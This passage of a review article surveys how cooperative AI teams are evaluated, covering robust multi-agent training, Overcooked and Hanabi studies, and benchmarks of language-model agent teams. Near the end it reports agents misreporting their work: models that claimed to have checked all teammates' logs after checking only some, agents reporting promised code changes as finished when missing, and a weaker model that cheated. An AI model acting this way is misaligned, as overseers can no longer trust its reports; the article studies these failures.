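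The contamination version uses the same formula as ordinary training with a smaller discount factor, $\gamma(1-\rho)$ instead of $\gamma$. It therefore makes agents more short-sighted, which may simply make learning easier. Li and colleagues found that smaller discount factors worked well when combined with other settings in short episodes.

### Heating a building in another climate

Qu and colleagues tested the methods in a simulated building where each agent controls the temperature of one zone. The reward penalises energy use and uncomfortable temperatures. They trained the teams with the climate of Tucson, Arizona, then tested them in Tucson in a different season and in New York in that same new season. The scores below run from 0 to 1. GroupDR is an earlier robust method that was trained with five climates.

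| Test | Factorisation | Ordinary training | Robust, total variation | Robust, contamination | GroupDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New season | VDN | 0.877 | 0.898 | 0.869 | 0.624 |
| New season | QMIX | 0.895 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.499 |
| New season | QTRAN | 0.816 | 0.861 | 0.825 | 0.508 |
| New season and climate | VDN | 0.440 | 0.627 | 0.551 | 0.624 |
| New season and climate | QMIX | 0.478 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.383 |
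| New season and climate | QTRAN | 0.654 | 0.733 | 0.682 | 0.520 |

The total variation version beat ordinary training in all six rows. With five training runs each, the clearest gain was for VDN in New York, at about three standard errors. The gains for QMIX and QTRAN there could be due to chance.

In the ordinary-training column, QTRAN ranked last of the three methods when only the season changed, but first when the climate changed too. Someone choosing a method by its score under the milder change would have picked QMIX, which scored 0.478 in New York, over QTRAN, which scored 0.654.

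The contamination formula assumes that the worst state has a value of zero, but rewards in this building are negative. Unless the researchers shifted the rewards for training, multiplying future reward by $1-\rho$ makes the future look better than it is, which is the opposite of preparing for the worst. Any gain would then have to come from something other than caution, perhaps the shorter horizon.

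### Does robustness cost reward?

Qu and colleagues report that, in several cases, robust training also raised the score in the undisturbed Tucson building, although designers often expect robustness to lower the ordinary score. They think the training reduced errors that arise because each agent sees only part of the building and acts alone.

If ordinary training had found the policy with the highest possible undisturbed reward, no robust policy could earn more. If a robust policy does earn more, ordinary training stopped short of the best policy, which is common for neural networks and especially for teams. A trade-off between score and robustness limits the best policies, but a team that is still far from that limit can improve on both.

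Closer to the limit, training for robustness may lower performance, but the loss can be small. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained teams to find routes across a shared grid while a program distorted their observations. The best method restored performance under attack to 77.5% and reduced performance without interference by less than one percentage point. The loss can also be large. In Tucson's new season, GroupDR scored 0.499 with QMIX, while ordinary training scored 0.895.

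Designers also have to choose how much caution to train into a team. Qu and colleagues tested their contamination version in the strategy game StarCraft II as well, adding noise to the positions of enemy units. As they increased $\rho$, making the agents more cautious, the win rate under noise first rose and then fell, because very cautious agents prepared for changes much worse than the ones they met. For the building, they chose $\rho$ by training in Tucson and testing in the climates of Tampa and Honolulu. Choosing it by the Tucson score alone would have favoured the value best suited to Tucson, even if it did worse in other climates.

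## High team reward with little cooperation

A team's reward doesn't show which partner earned it. In Counter Circuit, the kitchen with a loop around a central counter, a score of 160 (eight soups) could mean that each cook made four, that they made all eight together, or that a person made all eight while the agent contributed nothing.

Both cooks receive the full reward no matter who does the work, so an agent has little reason to help a partner who can manage alone. Carroll and colleagues' agents, for instance, learned to leave the work to a competent simulated human. Real people can also make up for a poor partner. At 20 points per soup, a person who can deliver five soups alone brings the team score to 100 even if the agent only keeps out of the way. If the agent and a beginner each deliver two soups, their team scores only 80. Comparing each team's score with what the same person earns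 alone would show whether the agent helped.

The problem also arises in teams without people. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) had agents choose among tasks at different places. If several agents chose the same task, the nearest one got it and the others lost a turn. Teams with nearly identical reward could differ substantially in how they coordinated, and a penalty for choosing the same task changed the agents' behaviour but had little effect on the reward.

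### Required and optional cooperation

Cooperation is required if the team can reach its goal only when every member takes part, and optional if one member could reach it alone. Forced Coordination requires cooperation, but in Counter Circuit it is optional because either cook can make soup alone, though more slowly.

When cooperation is optional, learning agents may never discover that it helps. An agent that leaves an onion on the counter gets no reward unless its partner picks it up, which the partner usually won't do early in training. Carrying the onion round works whatever the partner does. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is Helping Whom?* that agents therefore tend to settle on working separately, and that their reward then doesn't reveal how badly they respond to a partner who wants to cooperate. To test this, they counted how often the cooks in these two kitchens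 used each other's actions.

### An onion on the counter

The measure comes from automated planning, where a program describes each action by the facts that must hold beforehand (its preconditions) and the facts it makes true or false. If Alice puts an onion on the counter and Bob picks it up, Alice's action makes "there is an onion on the counter" true, which is a precondition of Bob's action.

The two actions form an interdependence. In general, player $j$ acts at time $t_0$, player $i$ acts $k$ timesteps later, and

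$$\text{add}(a_j^{t_0})\subseteq\text{pre}(a_i^{t_0+k})$$

where "add" stands for the facts that an action makes true and "pre" for its preconditions. An interdependence is constructive if it also meets two conditions:

1. The object contributes to the goal. If Bob puts the onion in a pot and somebody delivers the soup, the hand-over counts. If he leaves it on another counter until the game ends, it doesn't.
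2. The object doesn't go round in a circle. Alice must not get the onion back in the same state later, and Bob must not have held it in that state before.

The second condition stops two cooks from raising their count by passing one onion back and forth, but it can also exclude real help. Biswas and colleagues describe a nurse who hands a medical kit to a colleague to free both hands, then takes it back and treats a victim. The condition excludes this exchange because the kit returns to the nurse, even though the colleague helped. They propose recording in the kit's state that it changed hands temporarily, which requires someone to foresee such cases.

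The measure also covers only cooperation that involves an object. A cook who steps aside in a narrow corridor gets no credit for it, though moving aside counts as a correct response in Knott and colleagues' behavioural tests.

### Four agents and four kinds of partner

Biswas and colleagues tested agents trained by four methods: fictitious co-play (FCP), MEP, HSP and COLE. All four train an agent with a varied population of partners. The researchers paired each agent with a copy of itself, a human proxy (a model trained on human play), a scripted cook and people.

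They recruited 36 students, of whom five took part in a pilot and 31 in the final study. In the table for Counter Circuit, each cell gives the average reward first and then the average number of constructive interdependencies:

| Agent | Copy of itself | Human proxy | Scripted cook | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 / 10.23 | 100 / 7.52 | 36 / 0.60 | 76 / 1.89 |
| MEP | 100 / 1.05 | 140 / 1.05 | 43 / 0.83 | 50 / 0.92 |
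| HSP | 120 / 1.82 | 160 / 4.50 | 0 / 0 | 41 / 1.38 |
| FCP | 60 / 0 | 100 / 6.02 | 0 / 0 | 23 / 0.97 |

They didn't use the scripted cook in Forced Coordination, where the results were:

| Agent | Copy of itself | Human proxy | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 200 / 30.43 | 200 / 35.00 | 57 / 11.37 |
| MEP | 140 / 29.50 | 180 / 29.50 | 44 / 8.69 |
| HSP | 100 / 22.87 | 180 / 30.00 | 61 / 12.05 |
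| FCP | 80 / 16.00 | 120 / 24.00 | 35 / 7.06 |

In teams with people, reward correlated strongly with constructive interdependence in Forced Coordination (0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19). Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward can be used to measure cooperation when cooperation is required, but not when it is optional.

The first half of that conclusion is almost a matter of arithmetic. Every soup in Forced Coordination needs three onions and a dish from the other room, so a 20-point soup takes at least four hand-overs, or one for every 5 points. Dividing the four agents' average rewards with people by five gives 11.37, 8.82, 12.11 and 7.07, which almost exactly match the numbers of interdependencies in the table. The number of hand-overs in this kitchen therefore adds little information beyond the number of soups.

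The correlation of 0.19 is more informative because nothing in Counter Circuit forces the two measures to be correlated. Reward accounts for about 4% of the variation in interdependence there. The paper doesn't specify what each data point is, but the small p-value reported for the 0.81 correlation requires more than a dozen points, so they are probably individual games. Across the four agents' averages in Counter Circuit, the correlation is 0.79 when the agents play with people and −0.66 when they play with the human proxy. Four agents are too few for either figure to be strong evidence, but the figures show how much the correlation can depend on the partner and on whether one compares games or agents.

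Some of the published counts also look unreliable. COLE earned 200 points with its copy in Forced Coordination, which requires ten soups and at least 40 hand-overs, but the table lists 30.43. Either the program missed some hand-overs or the two averages come from different games. In each kitchen, MEP has exactly the same interdependence with its copy as with the human proxy, even though the rewards differ. This could be a copying error. These problems don't affect the broad contrast between the two kitchens, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between agents.

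### From 160 points to none

HSP scored 160 points with the human proxy in Counter Circuit, the highest reward of the four agents. (The paper's text gives MEP's 140 as the highest, which contradicts its table.) HSP averaged zero over 50 runs with the scripted cook in the same kitchen.

The scripted cook follows a simple plan that Carroll and colleagues described. It puts onions on the central counter, and its partner is supposed to take them, fill the pot and serve the soup. HSP took none of the onions.

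The two scores may not come from episodes of equal length. The paper describes the task as delivering three soups within a fixed time limit, but 160 points means eight soups. Rounds with people lasted 60 seconds, and it gives no common length for the simulated games. The drop from 160 to zero therefore doesn't measure exactly how much worse HSP did. But lack of time can't explain the zero, since MEP averaged about two soups when paired with the same scripted cook, and COLE averaged nearly as many.

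HSP's zero is also worse than the result of simply not cooperating, since a cook that ignored the onions on the counter could normally still fetch its own and make soup alone. HSP may have stalled because the counter was unusually full, as Gessler and colleagues' test agents did among stray plates. Or the scripted cook may have blocked the way to the onion dispensers, leaving the counter as the only source of onions. Knott and colleagues' test with a blocked dispenser covers this situation. Recordings of HSP's position would help decide between these explanations.

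Even COLE and MEP made little use of the scripted cook's help. COLE's team had 0.60 constructive interdependencies, out of an estimated 4.43 possible if both cooks had followed the plan. MEP's team had 0.83 out of 6.59. (The paper's text gives 1.83 for MEP, but its table gives 0.83.) The estimated maximums are zero for HSP and FCP, so they seem to depend on how many soups each team delivered and probably understate how much cooperation the plan made possible.

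### How often agents ignored an offer

The researchers also counted offers, meaning actions that could have let the partner do something useful, such as putting an onion on the counter. The table shows the percentage of offers that the agents did not take up:

| Agent | Scripted cook, Counter Circuit | People, Counter Circuit | People, Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 89% | 70% | 38% |
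| MEP | 76% | 82% | 40% |
| HSP | 100% | 81% | 41% |
| FCP | 100% | 98% | 37% |

These rates probably overstate how often the agents turned down help. A person may put an onion down just to pick up a dish, and this counts as an offer. Even in Forced Coordination, where the agents had to accept objects to earn anything, they left more than a third of offers unused. Some of those objects were presumably surplus or arrived too late. The difference between the kitchens is still large, and it is hard to see why people would put down so many more unwanted onions in Counter Circuit.

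The players had a somewhat better impression. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their Counter Circuit partners 3.33 on average for responding to their attempts to work together and 3.31 for trying to work with them. Both averages are significantly above the neutral 3, although the test treats 169 ratings as independent when each person gave several. Biswas and colleagues take this as a warning about relying on people's impressions. The players may instead have noticed help that the measure leaves out, such as an agent making room for them.

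### When working separately makes sense

Low interdependence is sometimes efficient. Passing an onion over the counter takes two extra interactions, one to put it down and one to pick it up, so a soup made from three passed onions takes fifteen interactions instead of nine. Passing is worthwhile if it saves enough walking, but in a kitchen with onions beside the pots, two cooks who each make whole soups would lose time by passing anything.

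In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP each scored 120 points when paired with copies of themselves, but COLE's team had 10.23 constructive interdependencies and HSP's had 1.82. Biswas and colleagues use this pair to show that teams with the same reward can differ greatly in how much they coordinate. However, the additional hand-overs earned COLE's team no extra points, so a designer who cares only about how many soups two copies of one agent deliver has no reason to prefer COLE.

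Working separately can even make an agent more robust, because a cook that gets its own onions can keep working when its partner stops. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that their cooperative plan is faster but risks failure if the other cook doesn't do its part. An agent that never passes anything might therefore do well on Knott and colleagues' tests with a motionless partner.

Cardei and colleagues warn against judging coordination by any single measure of this kind and recommend reading such measures alongside the reward. Agents that rarely get in each other's way may be coordinating well or hardly doing anything. Hand-overs should also be read alongside the reward, but few hand-overs with a high reward may still mean that the agents worked efficiently on their own, that one partner did all the work, or that an agent ignored offers of help. Telling these apart requires knowing who made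 the soups and what the other cook was trying to do.

The scripted cook supplies the second piece of information, so it is better evidence about robustness than the counts from ordinary games. Its behaviour is fixed and its purpose is clear, and COLE's and MEP's results show that a team could earn points with it. Soups made independently could justify an agent's low interdependence count, but HSP and FCP produced no soups with the scripted cook.

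Reward did reveal this failure, since a score of zero with a helpful partner is as clear a warning as any behavioural test could give. The misleading figure was HSP's score with the human proxy. In Counter Circuit, HSP scored highest with the proxy and COLE tied with FCP for last, whereas with people COLE came first and HSP third. Scores with the scripted cook separated COLE and MEP, the two agents that did best with people, from the two that did worst. With four agents this could easily be luck, but a scripted partner takes little effort to run and seems worth adding to any set of validation partners.

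### A reward for cooperating

If ordinary reward gives agents no reason to use each other's help, a designer could pay them for it. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents with the reward

$$r_{\text{modified}}=r_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,r_{\text{teaming}}$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the usual reward for soup, $r_{\text{teaming}}$ measures constructive interdependence and $\alpha$ is 0.3. They compared these agents with others that trained on the usual reward alone, for 5 million timesteps in both cases.

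Constructive interdependence rose throughout training for all three methods with the added reward but hardly changed without it. The reward for soup was about the same either way, so the agents learned to cooperate more without delivering noticeably less soup.

Agents predictably do more of what earns them reward, and some of the new hand-overs may have been pointless. The two conditions for constructive interdependence exclude an onion that goes in circles, but they allow one that a cook passes to another who was already standing next to the dispenser. Since the teams delivered no more soup, the hand-overs apparently didn't save much time. A better test of robustness would be to pair the retrained agents with the scripted cook again, or with people, and check whether they now take the onions they are offered, but the paper reports only the training curves.

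### What people prefer in a partner

People who play with an agent notice things that a total score doesn't show, such as the agent ignoring a hint. Someone may like an agent that has never faced a difficult situation, so people's preferences aren't a test of robustness. But if people preferred whichever agent earned the most, there would be less reason to worry about what the reward doesn't measure.

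Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) reported an early comparison in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. They had 29 people play three games of the card game Hanabi with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. They expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to like it more, because other-play discourages private codes.

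Scores with SmartBot and with the learned other-play agent did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and considered it the better player. One participant complained about the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Experienced players rated that agent much lower than novices did.

With 29 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference in score. Three participants reached 24 of the possible 25 points in a game with the other-play agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with that agent and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Yet all three chose the strongest available preference for SmartBot.

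*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger study of 241 people. Each person played four games with each of two agents, drawn from a pool of eight, and could earn an extra dollar for each point of their average score. After each set of games, players answered questions about trust, predictability and teamwork, and the researchers summed their answers into a teamwork rating.

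The researchers then looked for measures that predicted this rating. Most came from games between agents, without any people. One of the eight agents, RandomBot, picked its moves at random, and because it was extreme on many measures they calculated the correlations both with and without it:

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous coordination (how closely one player's move relates to the other's) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
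| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Cross-play score with agents trained by the same method | not calculated | 0.23 |
| Score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score with other kinds of agent | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

When RandomBot is excluded, the score people achieved with an agent accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how they rated it. Scores from cross-play with other kinds of agent, which is meant to be the more demanding test, had no significant relationship with the ratings. The two agents with the highest scores in this cross-play, including the other-play agent, got low ratings.

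None of the other measures predicts ratings well either, and the best accounts for about 11% of the variation. Their ranking is also uncertain, because measures taken from games between agents give only one average per agent. Without RandomBot, each of those correlations depends on at most seven agents, however many people rated them. The correlation for variety of actions changes sign when one agent is removed.

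As in Ruhdorfer's Overcooked data, much of the correlation between self-play score and how much people like an agent comes from including one very poor agent. The score can identify the worst partner without predicting which of the competent agents people will like.

Discarding a card is a mistake with any partner if the agent's information shows that the card is playable, so the frequency of this mistake works rather like a behavioural test. The researchers calculate that a 1-percentage-point rise in the mistake goes with a 9-point fall in a rating out of 35. This extrapolates well beyond their data, since none of the seven ordinary agents made the mistake on more than about 0.5% of moves. More direct evidence comes from a button that players could press when a move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, 43% were for cards that the agent's information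 already showed to be unplayable.

In the larger study, agents trained by off-belief learning, which teaches play grounded in the game itself rather than in conventions, got some of the highest ratings. People's dislike of the other-play agent in the earlier study was therefore not a dislike of learned agents in general.

Questionnaires about teamwork need to be checked, because players might give high ratings just because the game went well. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires, one about how cooperative a partner seems in a single task and another about the feeling of being a team. Part of the evidence comes from 94 people who played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent, and found out whether a partner was human only after the games. Across the studies, both questionnaires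 distinguished better partners from worse ones. Evaluators could use them alongside the game score.

### Control and reward in the kitchen

In Overcooked, reward and preference went together in Zhang and colleagues' 73-person study but not in Jha and colleagues' study.

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) found both patterns with one type of agent in *Controllable Complementarity*. During training, the agent receives a set of weights that changes from episode to episode, and its own reward becomes

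$$r'=R+\sum_k \psi_k(\omega_k)$$

where $R$ is the usual shared reward and $\psi_k$ is a bonus or penalty for one kind of job: putting onions in a pot, putting soup in a dish, or delivering it. The weight $\omega_k$ determines whether the agent gains or loses by doing that job itself. Because the agent can see the weights, it learns to behave differently for each combination. A person can later use them as controls, with the settings "encourage", "neutral" and "discourage".

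In the first experiment, 59 people compared an ordinary self-play agent with this agent, whose controls were hidden and set to neutral. They delivered significantly more soups with the new agent, and preferred it, in all four layouts other than Forced Coordination. Choosing between these two agents by their reward with people would therefore have matched most players' preference.

The second experiment, with 116 people, used only the new type of agent. In some rounds people could choose its settings, in others they could see the settings but not change them, and in the rest they could not see them. After each round they rated the partner on a 21-point scale.

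With the number of soups held constant, letting people choose the agent's settings raised their enjoyment rating by an estimated 1.39 points and their effectiveness rating by 1.55, compared with hiding the settings. One extra soup per round raised the ratings slightly less, by 1.23 and 1.25 points. Seeing the settings without being able to choose them made the agent seem more predictable but didn't significantly change how enjoyable or effective it seemed.

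Reward mattered a good deal to these players, but other things did too. Reward also seems to have mattered more than in Hanabi. One possible reason is that a Hanabi score depends partly on the shuffle, and a single run of mistakes can end the game early, so players may not blame their partner for a low score.

The settings people chose in the final round are harder to interpret. In three of the five layouts, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although teams delivered as many soups or more with other settings. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people gave up some reward for a more predictable partner. But players had tried the controls in only three earlier rounds of the same layout, so many may not have known which settings worked best. In Forced Coordination, where only the agent could reach the pots and the serving area, the vast majority of players encouraged it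 to do everything.

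## Teams of language-model agents

An Overcooked agent learns one game from scratch and usually can't talk to its partner. A language-model agent, which reads and writes text and can use tools such as a file editor, starts with broad skills and can ask what the partner wants. That might prevent many of the failures seen in trained game agents, because partners who can talk would have little need for private conventions to coordinate their actions.

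Researchers usually score these agents by success rate, the percentage of tasks that an agent or team completes. A program normally checks each result by comparing it with a known answer or running software tests. To test robustness, researchers repeat the tasks with a change, such as rewording the instructions, replacing a teammate with an unreliable one, or having two agents edit the same code at once.

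Some simply run the task again. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of its runs on task $t$, its consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks has a success rate of 50% and a consistency of 1, while an agent that solves each task half the time has the same success rate but a consistency that averages only about 0.2 over five runs. In tests of agents working alone, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Faulty tools had little effect on most of these models, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

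### Colleagues who give bad information

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, tested 13 models as the main agent in a team. The main agent has to decide which of three candidates, if any, meets a list of conditions, and then calculate a figure such as the candidate's total pay. The other agents hold the facts in private records, so the main agent has to ask for them. These other agents all run on one DeepSeek model, so every main agent has the same kind of partner.

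The researchers built 1,000 such tasks, each in four versions with the same correct answer. In the reliable version, every colleague replies correctly. In the others, one colleague makes a mistake at first:

- Wrong context: the colleague reports a failed security clearance from April, say, when the question was about March.
- Too vague: the colleague gives a candidate's experience as 5 to 30 years when the job requires 12.
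- Silent: the colleague overlooks the first request.

A suitable follow-up question gets the right information in each case. Eight models succeeded in more than 96% of the reliable tasks:

| Main agent | Reliable | Wrong context | Too vague | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| Hy4-Flash | 99.2% | 55.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1% | 45.5% | 90.5% | 51.9% |
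| Hy4 | 98.8% | 91.2% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
| Qwen4-Max | 98.2% | 85.1% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.4% | 35.1% | 87.8% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

Claude Opus 5 came last of the eight models with reliable colleagues but second when a colleague answered about the wrong context. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than Opus with reliable colleagues but only about half as well in the wrong-context tasks.

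The published figures for all 13 models are enough to calculate how well success with reliable colleagues predicts success with faulty ones. The rank correlations are:

| Colleague's mistake | All 13 models | The 8 models above 96% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong context | 0.71 | −0.07 |
| Too vague | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| Silent | 0.72 | 0.49 |

This is similar to Ruhdorfer's result in Overcooked, where reward separated poor agents from competent ones but didn't predict which competent agent was most robust. With only eight models, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.07 runs from about −0.74 to 0.67, so a moderate correlation in either direction is possible. The reliable tasks were also too easy to separate the best models, whose success rates differ by only 2.6 percentage points. Scores on harder tasks might be more predictive.

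Among these eight models, success in the wrong-context tasks has a rank correlation of 0.81 with success in the vague ones but only 0.08 with success in the silent ones. A plausible reason is that agents have to check a reply to tell that it is wrong or vague, whereas a missing reply is obvious. Li and colleagues similarly found that robustness in trained teams carried over better between similar disturbances than between different ones.

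Tasks were much harder when several colleagues made mistakes at once. Huang et al. tested six models on a version of the tasks in which three colleagues each made a different one of these mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.6% of these tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 45.2%. Both rates are lower than the roughly 34% and 65% predicted by multiplying each model's success rates for the separate mistakes, which assumes that the mistakes cause failures independently.

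### A calm team and a difficult teammate

A newer benchmark gives more support to the ordinary score as a predictor of robustness. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 240 tasks drawn from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and coding problems. Each model tried every task alone with all the facts, in a calm team, and in a team facing a difficulty. In most tasks, the difficulty is a scripted teammate who, for example, pushes for an unsafe shortcut or withdraws after becoming upset. In others, the model takes over work in which a weaker model has cheated.

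The researchers counted only tasks that the model had solved alone, because a model that can't do a task at all reveals nothing about its teamwork by failing. These are the results for nine of the models:

| Model | Tasks solved alone | Calm team | Team with a difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 230 | 96.8% | 76.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 97.9% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 227 | 95.9% | 71.0% |
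| Claude Fable 5.1 | 186 | 96.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 231 | 92.3% | 65.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 201 | 88.1% | 59.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 220 | 94.6% | 55.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 212 | 84.3% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 202 | 86.1% | 39.4% |

Across the 18 models with published results at their default settings, the rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.89. Among the seven models that scored above 92% in a calm team, it is still 0.86, although their calm scores are so close that luck partly determines their order. The models with the highest ordinary scores therefore mostly handled difficulties best too. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, which had almost the same score in a calm team but differed by 11 points in the harder version. Part of that gap could come from the tasks, since Fable solved fewer alone, so the researchers scored it on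 a smaller set.

This benchmark may agree better with the ordinary score because it averages over eight aspects of teamwork, so a weakness in one can have little effect on the total. Negotiation is a large exception that the average obscures. In the negotiation tasks, the model is told to divide resources with a teammate in the way that is worth most to both together, but the scripted teammate demands a different split and threatens to leave. Across 18 models, scores on these tasks have a rank correlation of −0.29 with overall scores in a calm team, which is not distinguishable from zero.

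The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found the best split in 84% of negotiations with a normal teammate. Under pressure, they fully succeeded in only 14% and accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 81%. The deals they made were still worth 95% of the best possible total on average, so point totals barely reflect the failure.

Whether giving way was wrong is debatable, since the alternative might have been no deal. The scoring gives half marks for holding firm without reaching the best deal, so a model can score well by refusing to concede. Nemotron 3 Ultra had the highest negotiation score but the second-lowest overall score.

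Wu and colleagues also compared six models at two levels of reasoning effort, which determines how much text a model generates before it acts. More effort raised the overall score of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points. On average, models also got better at taking the initiative and responding to an upset teammate, but all six scored lower on negotiation. Adding prediction tasks to Ruhdorfer's Overcooked agents had similarly mixed effects.

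Even perfect behaviour in a small team may not carry over to a larger one. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 passed every test of reporting a teammate's misconduct. They then reviewed the work of more teammates, one of which had deleted evidence of a forbidden change. In 74% of runs with 16 teammates, the two models checked only some of the teammates' logs, missed the deletion and still made a claim about all the logs. They never did this with four or fewer teammates. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol checked all 16 logs every time.

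### Two programmers on one project

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests teamwork without scripting a faulty teammate. It asks pairs of agents to add two features to the same open-source codebase. The agents work on separate copies and can't see each other's changes, but they can exchange messages. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo version, one agent adds both features.

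Each pair consists of two copies of the same model, so its success rate resembles a self-play score. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Out of 652 tasks, they completed:

| Model | Solo | Pair | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 60% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 46% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 68% |

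Khatua and colleagues calculated the share retained from success rates at ten levels of difficulty, so it differs from the simple ratio of the two counts. The five models rank in the same order alone and in pairs, although the researchers conclude that coding ability doesn't predict the ability to coordinate. Only the share retained ranks the models differently, and its rank correlation with solo success is −0.3. Qwen3-30B retained the most but completed the fewest tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that very weak models may have little performance left to lose.

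In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, adding agents lowered success from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent had just added one more feature that could fail independently, success would have fallen only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

### Coordination or individual skill?

A team can fail because one agent writes bad code, regardless of its partner. The solo runs only partly control for this, because an agent working alone also has the advantage of seeing all the code. Khatua and colleagues therefore required evidence from the agents' conversation before labelling a failure as a coordination failure. If only the code was faulty, they treated it as an individual error.

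They read through 50 failed attempts and sorted the causes of poor coordination into three groups:

- Wrong expectations (42%): an agent hears its partner's plan but carries on as if the partner's code won't exist.
- Broken commitments (32%): an agent promises a change, even reports it as finished, and the change is missing.
- Poor communication (26%): one agent asks which approach the other prefers, for example, and gets no answer.

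These percentages are rough because they come from the researchers' reading of a small sample, but they show why being able to talk wasn't enough. With GPT-5, messages raised the share of tasks that passed after an ordinary automatic merge from 13.9% to 20.4%. But after the researchers used further tools to resolve conflicting edits, the pairs succeeded in 27.9% of tasks with or without messages.

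In one failed task, both agents had to extend the same function. They exchanged more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which lines, and agreed on where the changes would go but not on what the code should do. One agent correctly said that a new setting should be off by default, but the other later reported that it was on, and neither noticed the contradiction.

Huang et al. used hints to separate the two kinds of failure. They started six models at the point where a colleague had made a mistake, then gave increasingly specific hints: that something was wrong, which reply was affected, what the fault was and finally what to do about it. In the wrong-context tasks, more specific hints brought four models close to the success rates they had with reliable colleagues. These models could evidently use the right information but hadn't recognised that they needed to ask for it. The other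 two remained far behind even when told what to do, which suggests that they also had trouble correcting their conclusions.

GPT-5.6 Sol asked a follow-up question in only 46.6% of the wrong-context tasks, whereas Claude Opus 5 did so in 90.8%. With a silent colleague, both models succeeded more than 95% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol needed an average of 4.97 rounds of interaction, while Opus 5 needed 3.24. Much of the difference came from GPT-5.6 Sol waiting.

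In 46% of the 5,415 failed runs that Wu and colleagues examined, the model's messages showed signs that it had recognised the problem before it failed. The proportion was between 63% and 88% in tasks involving unsafe pressure, misconduct, distraction, conflict or inherited work, so failures there usually occurred because the model didn't act on a problem it had recognised. It was only 12% to 20% when the task was to obtain a missing fact, respond to an upset colleague or take the initiative. These figures are minimums, because a model can recognise a problem without mentioning it.

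Taking the initiative was also hard for older models in the cooking game. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put two agents in separate halves of a kitchen and gave only one of them the recipe. It measured success and how often the agents made useful requests and responded usefully to them. Most of the larger models were better at responding than at asking. Success on easy tasks was a poor guide to success on harder ones. o1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B each completed 70% of the simplest tasks, but 2% and 42% respectively at the next level. All ten models tested are now long out of date.

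### What carries over from trained game agents

Other comparisons of general ability with teamwork give mixed results. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.16) between the general ability of eight earlier models and the performance of ten-agent teams, and o3-mini's team did about three times as well as that of the more capable o3. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), teams met safety goals less well than single agents in most tests, and the gap did not clearly grow or shrink with capability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that general ability predicted much of the teamwork score. These studies used different types of task and models of different ages, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

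Private conventions may be less of a problem for language models, at least when they write a strategy in advance. Chirra and colleagues had language models write programs using only feedback from self-play, and these programs achieved the best results so far in OvercookedV2 and Yokai. Self-play had left conventionally trained agents in OvercookedV2 with conventions that unfamiliar partners misread. A strategy written as code may contain fewer arbitrary habits than one that a network learned by trial and error. For Hanabi, where people often agree on conventions beforehand, the researchers gave the models those conventions in plain language. The resulting programs outperformed earlier methods when paired with a bot they hadn't trained with.

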